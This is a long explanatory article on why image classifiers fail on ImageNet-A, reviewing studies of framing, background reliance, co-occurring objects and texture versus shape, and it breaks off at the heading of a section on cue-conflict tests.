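The larger problem is that identifying the right answer among the 36 requires knowing the label, so the network in effect gets to name many candidate classes. AlexNet succeeds on 31.37% of the photographs if any of 36 tries counts, but on only 4.65% when its own confidence determines which answer from the enlarged crops is used. The meaningful comparisons allow one answer per photograph, above all the 16.11% with enlarged crops against the 3.04% without enlargement.

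### What remains after cropping

Judging by the hand crops, framing accounts for about a fifth to a third of the gap between these networks and people. The true share may be higher, because some small objects have too few pixels for enlargement to help, and a tight crop can itself reduce accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) cropped ordinary ImageNet pictures to their largest labelled object, and the accuracy of eight recent models fell by 5.6 to 11.0 points. They suggest that models trained on full images are not suited to tight crops. A looser crop might therefore have helped the networks classify more of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly than the volunteers' boxes did.

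Wrong labels account for another part of what remains, since cropping can't correct them. One photograph that Li and colleagues removed was labelled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 photographs in ImageNet-A, or 6%, have wrong labels. They took the cases in which two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, agreed, and counted how often the label differed from their shared answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet. This assumes that the models are jointly wrong no more often on ImageNet-A, which is doubtful because its photographs were chosen to be hard, so the real number could well be lower.

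Framing matters less for CLIP. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, its ViT-L/14 model scored 71.28% on the full photographs, and zooming to the centre lowered its accuracy. They take this as a sign that CLIP already does something equivalent to zooming internally, although tight crops might just differ from the images it was trained on. Keeping the most confident answer from many enlarged crops raised its score to 76.57%, but using the standard ten crops without the extra zoom raised it further, to 78.25%.

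For the older networks, most of the errors remain after cropping. ResNet-50 misclassifies 75% of the hand-cropped images, ResNeXt-101 65%, and the better EfficientNet-B7 40%. Even allowing for bad labels and overly tight boxes, many of these errors must be failures to recognise the object. In ImageNet-A-Plus, where the object fills a normal share of the frame, ResNet-50 labelled a chameleon "lynx" and a red fox "flamingo".

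## Backgrounds as evidence for a class

Researchers have to keep the object the same and change the background to test whether the background's content, and not only the space it takes up, causes a classifier's errors.

A background may predict the class well enough that a classifier given only the snow from a polar bear photograph can name the missing bear more often than chance. A separate claim is that a conflicting background changes the answer, so that the classifier gets the same bear wrong on grass. Backgrounds could be highly predictive without ever changing an answer if the classifier relied on them only when the object was hard to make out. The photographs in ImageNet-A show their objects clearly, so the claim about conflicting backgrounds is the one that matters for explaining why classifiers fail on them.

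### Removing, isolating and swapping

To make a background-only picture, researchers black out the object, cover it with a strip of the surroundings, or use software to fill the hole with plausible scenery (inpainting). If the classifier still names the missing object more often than chance, the background predicts the class and the classifier has learned the connection. However, blacking out an object can leave its outline, which is also a cue to the class.

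An object-only picture shows the cut-out object on plain black, plain white or random noise. The fall in accuracy from the original photograph measures how much the classifier loses without a natural background. It doesn't measure the effect of a conflicting background, because these backgrounds shouldn't favour any class.

A swapped picture shows the cut-out object on the background of another photograph. Only this edit tests conflict between object and background, but it also has the worst side effects. The object may have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an impossible position, and any of these could cause an error. A good experiment therefore needs a control, such as the same object pasted onto the background of another photograph from its own class.

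### Animals at new camera locations

Some of the best-known early evidence came from unedited pictures. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or movement sets off. The scenery at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The team took 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a convolutional network on ten of the locations. They then tested it on other days at the same places and on nine new places. With empty frames left out, the error rates were:

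| Pictures | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

The species, the region and, roughly, the overall mix of classes were the same. Cropping removed only about half of the difference, when it should have removed nearly all of it if scenery were the whole problem. A new location also brings different lighting, cameras and angles, and the crops still contain some scenery around the animal. So the experiment shows that classifiers do much worse in new places, but not how much of that is due to the background. The pictures are also hard for other reasons. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses them to test models across regions, lists poor lighting, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and animals too close to the camera.

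### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, to create ImageNet-9, and then edited the pictures. Classifiers trained only on backgrounds got around 40 to 50% of unedited pictures right, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds carry information about the class. A ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet used less of this information, scoring 17.8% on pictures whose object was covered with a strip of background.

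The same network's results on swapped pictures show why the control matters:

| Picture | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell by 20 points in all. The cutting and pasting, or the loss of that particular background, accounted for 14 of those points, and changing the background's class accounted for the other 6. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks in the paper, changing the background's class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

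Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. Like the "optimal zoom" scores, this figure counts an object if any one of many tries succeeds. With 400 backgrounds to choose from, each with an independent 0.5% chance of changing the answer, about 87% of objects would fail on at least one. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because some backgrounds change the answer far more often than others. One insect background led a ResNet-50 to answer "insect" for about half of the objects that weren't insects.

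Classes also differ greatly in how much a network relies on the background to recognize them. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the background regions that a network associates with a class. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 23% on loggerhead turtles and by 65 percentage points on three-toed sloths. The paper displays these classes as examples, so they are probably among the more extreme.

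The size of the effect also depends on the training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, it scored 17 points higher on such pictures than a classifier trained on the originals. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land. In its training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on the full set scored 75% on its worst combination of bird and background. Trained without the 5% of exceptions, it scored 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on automatically swapped backgrounds raised that to about 92%, still without any of the exceptions. A conflicting background can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when the training data contain no counterexamples, but ImageNet's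 backgrounds are rarely that uniform.

### Grading the mismatch

A random background may suit an object fairly well or not at all. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and conflicting with a scale. They took the scale from the classifiers' own weights. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the list of final-layer weights for class $i$, the distance between two classes is

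$$D_{ij} = 1-\frac{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}$$

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The team computed it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure, birds are close to other birds, and coral reefs are close to sea creatures. For each background, the team then ranked the classes by their distance from the object originally there. A hen has a low rank when it replaces another bird and a high rank when it replaces a television.

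The team removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet validation photographs by inpainting, and a person checked each result. They then pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds to make 953,862 composites, and tested 35 models on them. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and one version of CLIP.

Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on backgrounds alone, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. Other wrong answers, such as "seashore" and "valley", correctly described the scene. Accuracy on objects alone was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore rely mainly on the object but also benefit from the background.

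Every model's accuracy on the composites fell as the mismatch grew. Between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 furthest, accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, with drops of about 9 to 19 points across models. Both groups are composites, so the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting in general largely cancels out.

Models from families that had no part in building the scale also lost 13.3 points of accuracy on average, which is evidence against the concern that using classifier weights to predict classifier errors is circular. Accuracy again fell, by 8 to 12 points, with new scales built from three independently pretrained networks. With distances based on the WordNet dictionary or on how alike the classes' photographs look, accuracy instead fell and then recovered.

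So it isn't simply true that an object becomes harder to recognise the more out of place it is. One possible reason lies in how the final layer works. Suppose that the picture's features are roughly a sum of object features $\mathbf{f}_o$ and background features $\mathbf{f}_b$. The score for the object's class is then

$$\mathbf{w}_o\cdot\mathbf{f}_o+\mathbf{w}_o\cdot\mathbf{f}_b$$

If the background features resemble those of the object that used to be there, the second term is larger when the two classes have similar weights. A background that once held another bird would add more to the score for "hen" than one that once held a television. Distances between classes computed from the weights would capture this difference, but distances based on a dictionary might not.

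### Artefacts, and backgrounds that help

Composites could differ in other ways that correlate with distance. If the objects at high ranks were smaller, for instance, size would explain part of the fall. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties, including size, position and outline, and found almost no correlation between any of them and rank. However, some cut-outs are easier to recognise than others. When the team adjusted for the average difficulty of each cut-out and background, along with placement and size, the fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. Hard edges around the object explained almost none of the remaining fall. The adjustments can't rule out clashes between a particular object and its background, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right.

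The decline is also an average over backgrounds. For 184 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to fall as distance grew, but for the other 76 it tended to rise. The rise was strong for 25 of those 76 and weak for the other 51, many of which may be noise because each trend rests on only 20 points. Backgrounds that hindered recognition were mostly natural scenes, while those that helped were more often rooms, roads and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that almost anything might turn up in a living room, whereas open sea creates stronger expectations.

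### Errors in which the object was "found but lost"

When a network misclassifies a composite, it may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object but given the background more weight. Bersch and colleagues examined the inside of ViT-B/16 on 75,000 composites to distinguish these cases. This vision transformer gathers information from 196 image patches into one extra list of features, the CLS token, and its final layer computes the class scores from that list. Researchers can also apply the final layer's weights to a single patch to see which class it gives the highest score.

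The team called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches favoured the object's class but the final answer was wrong. Such errors occurred on 14.1% of all composites and made up about a third of all errors. In 98.7% of them, the correct class was among the top five answers. Until the last layer, the patches and the CLS token both moved towards the object's class. In the last layer, the patches kept moving towards it, but the CLS token's answer moved away.

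The team corrected some of these errors with a simple rule, which swapped the top two answers whenever their scores were close, their classes were dissimilar, and the patches favouring the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. The rule fixed 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points. However, the team chose the thresholds on the same pictures it used to measure this gain, and the rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

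One of those four has no CLS token and averages its patches instead. It had about as many found-but-lost errors (14.9%), so the CLS token is probably not the cause. A more likely cause is that weaker evidence in many places outweighs strong evidence in a few, which also makes small objects hard to classify.

"Found" may be too strong a word, because a patch's features also reflect other parts of the picture. In the clearest correct cases, 142 of the 196 patches favoured the object's class, although the objects cover only about a tenth of the frame on average. The network has evidently spread information about the object across the picture by the last layers. In the found-but-lost errors, 54 patches favoured the right class, so that information may have spread only part of the way. In the other two-thirds of errors, fewer than 20 patches favoured the right class. Those errors account for most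 of the fall in accuracy with distance.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested the effect of backgrounds without cutting or pasting images. They downloaded animal photographs from iNaturalist, dropped those in which the animal was hidden or small, and labelled each background by hand. For each class, they chose the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the easy backgrounds and 5,926 on the hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures in the sky but 42% in trees.

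| Model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's training data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, more carefully filtered data | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

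The CLIP model used to choose the groups has the largest drop of all the models tested, as expected from the filtering. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these particular backgrounds. Because the groups were chosen using CLIP's errors, the comparison can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general. On a different test, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

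A more basic problem is that animals look different in different places. A vulture has its wings spread in the sky but usually folds them in a tree. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) make this objection in *Concept Regions Matter* and try to measure its importance. They blocked groups of patches inside a CLIP model to find which parts of each picture supported its answer. The model got 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group wrong, but the background was the main support for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively. By that count, background-driven errors rose from about 2.0% of the pictures to 3.4%, which explains less than a tenth of the gap between the groups. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah.

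That count is probably too low. If a cheetah in snow is labeled "snow leopard", most of the evidence for that label may come from its spotted coat, even if the classifier would have chosen the right cat without the snow. The method would then attribute the error to the animal. Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment also points to a larger effect. They used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. People rated how well the edits preserved the object at 4.86 out of 5, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). But the drop is measured against unedited photographs, so it includes any accuracy lost because of the editing itself.

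In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) automatically cropped CounterAnimal photographs around the animal. The accuracy gap between the groups shrank from 15.6 to 11.5 points for a ConvNeXt and from 9.5 to 7.9 for SigLIP 2. Crops keep some background, so they may understate its effect. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from differences in the animals' appearance. CounterAnimal shows that accuracy varies with the setting, but the pictures with swapped backgrounds are better evidence that the setting is the cause.

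### People use context too

A classifier can have good reason to use the background. People also use it, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. Janouskova and colleagues give the example of a dog that would be almost impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. In their tests on fungi, many of which grow only in certain surroundings, a classifier trained and tested on crops scored 45.0%, while one that used full pictures scored 47.6%. SigLIP 2 lost 5 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures when given only the crops.

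This is a good objection to treating all use of backgrounds as an error, but it doesn't explain the failures on ImageNet-A. People get about 90% of those photographs right, so the background seldom leads them to mislabel an object they can see clearly. It is harder to establish whether classifiers give backgrounds more weight than people do. Xiao and colleagues infer that classifiers do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs. A direct comparison would need people and classifiers to label the same pictures with swapped backgrounds. It is a separate question when relying on context is rational, and the answer depends on how reliable the context is.

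### From backgrounds to ImageNet-A

The argument that background reliance explains the errors on ImageNet-A has five steps:

1. Backgrounds predict classes in the training photographs.
2. Classifiers learn to use them.
3. A conflicting background can therefore change the answer even when the object is clear.
4. The photographs in ImageNet-A often have conflicting backgrounds.
5. On more usual backgrounds, the classifiers would have got many of these photographs right.

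The experiments on ImageNet-9 and on Bersch and colleagues' composites support the first three steps well. The claim that ImageNet-A often has conflicting backgrounds rests mostly on impressions and examples, like the photograph of a lynx on a bridge that a classifier labeled "park bench". Confirming the claim would require showing that such backgrounds are more common in ImageNet-A than among the pictures that the filter discarded.

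The last step has only indirect support. Janouskova and colleagues' automatic crops raised a ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 10.4% to 30.0%, and SigLIP 2's from 60.9% to 64.6%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the improvement can't all be due to removing a conflicting background. Conflicting backgrounds also can't easily explain the remaining errors, since a tight crop removes most of the scenery. A cleaner test would be to paste each object from ImageNet-A onto an ordinary background for its class, at the same size and position.

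Dividing the accuracy drop in the controlled experiments by the drop on ImageNet-A would not give the share of ImageNet-A errors that backgrounds cause. Conflicting backgrounds usually lower accuracy by only 6 to 19 points in the experiments. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports a drop of about 73 points for ResNet-101, from 77.2% on ImageNet's validation set to 4.5% on ImageNet-A. But the experiments average over all objects, whereas ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. A background that changes the answer for 14 objects in 100 could account for a large share of the errors that such a filter collects.

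A rough calculation shows how large. Let $e$ be the error rate on ordinary backgrounds, $\Delta$ the increase on badly mismatched ones, and $s$ the share of downloaded photographs that are badly mismatched. The share of errors due to the mismatch is then

$$\frac{s\Delta}{e+s\Delta}$$

With $e$ at 10% and $\Delta$ at 14.5 points, mismatched backgrounds would cause about 22% of the errors if a fifth of the photographs had them, and only 59% even if every photograph did. On these numbers, they could be an important cause of the errors but not the only one.

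The true share could be higher, because the objects in the composites were fairly large, about half the width or height of the frame. Many objects in ImageNet-A are much smaller, so the background can outweigh them more easily.

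## Objects that usually appear together

An object's context includes other objects as well as scenery. Two kinds of object co-occur if they appear in the same picture more often than they would by chance, as keyboards and computer mice do. Unlike a scene background, a companion object has its own outline, so an editor can remove it without changing the setting. It may also belong to a class the classifier can predict.

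Hummingbird feeders are the standard example. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) shows photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these feeders had bees on them, so "bee", which is also an ImageNet class, would have been a correct label. In an example from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller et al., 2024), a classifier answers "ski" for a photograph of a person wearing a ski mask in front of mountains. The photograph contains no skis, but both the mask and the scenery are associated with them.

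### False alarms and misses

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) distinguish two errors in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. A classifier may report a keyboard that isn't there because it has detected a monitor (a false alarm), or overlook a keyboard because there is no monitor nearby (a miss). A photograph in ImageNet-A could cause either error, by containing an object that usually appears with another class or by lacking one that usually appears with its own.

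A link between two objects can cause one error without the other. Let $p$ be the share of a class's pictures that show the companion, and $r$ the share of all other pictures that do. For an ideal statistician, the companion's presence multiplies the odds of the class by the first of these ratios, and its absence multiplies them by the second:

$$\frac{p}{r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

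Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures (another 15% show part of one) and in no other class. If we assume that one in 10,000 other pictures contains a feeder, to avoid dividing by zero, a feeder multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" by 1,500, while a missing feeder multiplies them by only 0.85. If people appeared in 95% of snorkel pictures and 20% of others, a person would multiply the odds of "snorkel" by less than 5, but the absence of people would divide them by 16. Networks don't calculate these odds exactly, but training rewards them for using the same regularities.

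Removing feeders from hummingbird pictures would therefore reveal almost nothing, even if the classifier mistook every lone feeder for a hummingbird. An ordinary test set would also reveal little, because it contains hardly any pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

### Finding the links

It is hard to guess in advance which accompanying objects a network has learned to use. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from the network's features and asked people what each one responded to. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes, because the features of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the class's score. Crowd workers looked at the pictures that activated each feature most, with heatmaps, and voted on whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or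 the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such feature.

The next experiment added noise to the regions that activated each feature and tested a standard ResNet-50 on the resulting images. The model recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) in the original pictures. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

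That count probably overstates the problem, because it can compare the spurious region where noise does the most damage with the least important part of the object. If noise covers a drake's head, for example, the network can still use the body. The test also doesn't separate objects that appear together from scenery like water. Because every picture contains the object, the test can detect only cases where the network misses it.

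*Hard ImageNet* concentrates on the worst cases. After *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes, there were 15 for which all five features were spurious, including skis, snorkels, hockey pucks, seat belts and keyboard space bars. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, in *Hard ImageNet*, had workers outline these objects and then removed them in three ways. The table gives the share of pictures for which two networks still named the missing object:

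| Picture | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object painted grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Box around the object painted grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Box covered with a neighbouring strip | 67.4% | 81.2% |

These networks had a new final layer and could predict only the 15 classes, so random guessing would pick the missing object about 7% of the time. The short list makes the results look worse than they are, because a ski slope without skis still fits "ski" better than "snorkel" or "seat belt". But DeiT-Small also predicted the missing object more than half the time when all 1,000 classes were available, several times its rate on a comparison set of 20 more typical classes.

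Moayeri and colleagues also found that a classifier can miss an object when its usual context is absent. They ranked the pictures in each class by the strength of their spurious cues, and a ResNet-50 was much less accurate on those with the weakest cues, such as pictures of snorkels without people or water. Framing could explain part of this dependence on context. The objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre, and the standard crop sometimes cuts them out completely, leaving only the context to classify. Fatima and colleagues also found that spurious cues tend to be stronger in pictures where the object is small.

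### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for false alarms. They split each class's score into a constant and a sum of contributions, each from one pattern of variation among the class's training pictures. For each pattern, software altered a plain grey image to increase that pattern's contribution. The pattern was suspect if, for example, the resulting image looked like a feeder with no bird but the network was still confident that it showed a hummingbird. One researcher went through ten patterns for every ImageNet class in about 13 hours, and a second checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The extended version of Salient ImageNet had found 630 in 357 classes, using looser criteria.

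For each of 100 of these features, the team collected 75 real photographs that show the feature but not the object. They then measured how well a model separates these photographs from pictures of the object. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that the model gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of only the feature. The final score is the average over all 100 classes. A perfect model would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two kinds of picture apart would score 0.5.

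| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet only | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders. Pretraining on it helps but doesn't remove the problem.

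The team used a form of adversarial filtration, keeping only photographs that at least two of four convolutional networks had got wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often feeders in general cause false alarms. The filter may also explain why ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, does worse on these photographs than the otherwise less accurate ViT-B when both are trained only on ImageNet.

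Neuhaus and colleagues also changed the first network so that the flagged patterns could no longer raise a class's score. Its separation score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The patterns had caused many false alarms but contributed little to ordinary accuracy.

### Removing and inserting objects

Shetty and colleagues tested particular links between objects by editing objects out of pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. Their classifier scored each kind separately. For a picture with a keyboard, they made one version without the keyboard and others that kept it but each lacked one other kind of object. The keyboard score should be lowest in the version without the keyboard. In one picture, however, it was 4.67 when the keyboard was removed and only 1.99 when just the monitors were removed.

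The scores were in the wrong order 34% of the time across all objects, and over 90% of the time for computer mice, although the classifier detected mice well by the usual measure. The 34% includes every case where even one removal put the scores in the wrong order. Using the average over the removals instead gives 24%. Scores in the wrong order also don't always produce a wrong answer.

Training on edited pictures, with a penalty for wrongly ordered scores, reduced failures from 34% to 25% overall and from 95% to about 36% for mice. Performance on ordinary pictures stayed the same, so the classifier had been relying on accompanying objects more than it needed to.

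Shetty and colleagues found a similar dependence in unedited street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the area it labeled as sidewalk and the correct area was 0.67 in pictures with cars and 0.40 in pictures without. Training on pictures with objects removed raised the score without cars to 0.46 and left the score with cars almost unchanged. This suggests that the missing cars were part of the cause, though pictures without cars could also be harder for other reasons.

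Inserting an object can also disrupt recognition. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. An object detector often failed to find the elephant, and in one position labelled it "chair". When the elephant was in some positions, the detector also stopped finding a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

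In a test on 29 pictures, pasting in another object substantially changed the detection of the original objects in 20.6% of the positions tried. Much of this was because the pasted object covered them. When it covered none of them, the figure fell to 4.5%. Pasting also creates unnatural edges, and detectors discard overlapping boxes, so one changed detection can affect another. Unfamiliar combinations can't be the whole explanation either, because Rosenfeld and colleagues got similar errors by copying an object to another place in the same picture. The results are therefore only weak evidence that classifiers rely on which objects usually appear together.

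### Removing patches in vision transformers

Painting over an object adds something artificial to the picture. Vision transformers offer a way around this, because they can process a picture with some patches left out. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed each of a picture's 196 patches (tokens) in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall for patch $k$, their main measure is

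$$\frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside the box}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside the box}}\Delta_k}$$

where the box is the one drawn around the labelled object. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object's box.

The comparison covered three versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in training. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the measure of context dependence averaged 0.64 for the version trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, which first learned from unlabelled pictures. The same architecture can therefore depend on context to very different degrees. The classes with the highest values included space bars and pucks, which are also in Hard ImageNet. In sports pictures, the influential patches were often on people.

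For the label-trained network, the average was higher (0.94) on pictures that at least one of the three got wrong. But this difference comes from the smaller objects. Where the object's box covered at most 40 patches, the averages were 0.88 for the correctly classified pictures and 1.63 for the others. Where it covered more than 120 patches, the averages were 0.51 and 0.39, the opposite of what we would expect if companions caused most errors.

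The method probably underestimates the effect of large companion objects, because removing one patch of a feeder leaves the rest visible. It also measures support for the correct class, so it can't show what led the network to a wrong one. Kang and colleagues note that small or badly drawn boxes can also raise the measure, because part of the object then lies outside the box.

Newer models that process both images and text still rely on accompanying objects to recognise things. *SpurLens* (2025) measures their misses and false alarms separately, using pictures of other classes to test for false alarms. LLaVA 1.6 recognised a tench (a freshwater fish) 18 points more often in pictures with a fishing rod. This was the largest gap among 32 candidate cues, so some of it may be due to chance.

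### When the unexpected answer is correct

An apparent co-occurrence error may be a correct answer. If a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn, "barn" is correct even though the label leaves it out. Such answers are easy to mistake for false alarms, because objects that often appear together are likely to both be in the picture.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures and found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them, about a fifth. Models scored roughly 10 points lower on these pictures than on the rest. The gap almost vanished when naming any object in the picture counted as correct.

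Estimates of how common such pictures are depend on which objects count. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16%, using an earlier set of corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators labelled every object that stood out at first sight, put it at 33.3%.

A model can also label these pictures correctly by relying on other objects that usually appear with the labelled one. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures, most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one, but models often still gave the official label. For example, they gave the label "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, to pictures where the military uniform is more prominent. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label, while the reverse is uncommon.

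Peychev and colleagues deal with the problem by first accepting any valid label. Their program then attributes a remaining error to co-occurrence if the wrong answer and a class in the picture are among 1,019 pairs that often appear together. It counts only false alarms. Of 52 errors by one model that Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had put down to spurious correlations, the program placed only 7 in that category. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the pairs include only ImageNet classes, which rules out bird feeders. Peychev and colleagues also choose the mildest explanation whenever several would fit.

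ImageNet-A has much less of this ambiguity, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that seemed to show just one of the 200 classes. If a classifier names another of the 200, that object should be absent from the photograph. The check wasn't perfect. Li and colleagues' volunteers discarded 127 photographs, but even if all of these showed several classes, they would make up less than 2% of the set.

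The same check excludes pictures in which an object appears with a companion from the 200 classes, so objects may lack their usual companions more often in ImageNet-A than in everyday photographs. Companions outside those classes, such as bird feeders and dumpsters, can still appear and cause false alarms.

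## Texture and colour in place of shape

Cropping a photograph tightly removes most of the scenery and nearby objects but leaves the object's own surface. ResNet-50 labelled a red fox "flamingo" even when the fox filled a normal share of the frame. One proposed reason is that classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture and colour, while people rely on shape. A classifier could then mislabel a photograph whenever the surface of the object, or of something near it, looks like that of something else.

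### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is a pattern with about the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur, scales or brickwork. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues use this definition in their 2018 paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They point out that many objects together can also form a texture, as in a picture packed with bottles.

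Global shape is the overall form of an object, including its outline. Local shape is the form of its parts, such as a beak, an eye or the rim of a wheel. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which have similar outlines but very different parts.

Researchers disagree about texture largely because they treat local shape differently. A patch 30 pixels wide can contain an eye or the tip of a beak. A network that used only such patches would ignore the bird's outline, but it wouldn't rely on texture alone.

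### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without using global shape. They changed ResNet-50 so that each of its features depends on only a small square of the picture. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every class in every square and averages the scores. The arrangement of the squares therefore makes no difference, and five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

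A BagNet using image patches 33 pixels wide included the correct class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

BagNet errors often make sense once the patches that determined the label are visible. One BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced green cucumber looked like the edges of apples. Another picture showed a miniskirt and some large letters, and the network labelled it "book jacket". VGG-16, an older convolutional network that processes the whole picture, also misclassified both.

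Brendel and Bethge also scrambled pictures, keeping the local patterns but destroying the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did. BagNets therefore show that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but not that ResNet-50 works that way. They also don't show that texture is enough, because a local shape such as a beak fits easily into 33 pixels.

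### The cue-conflict test

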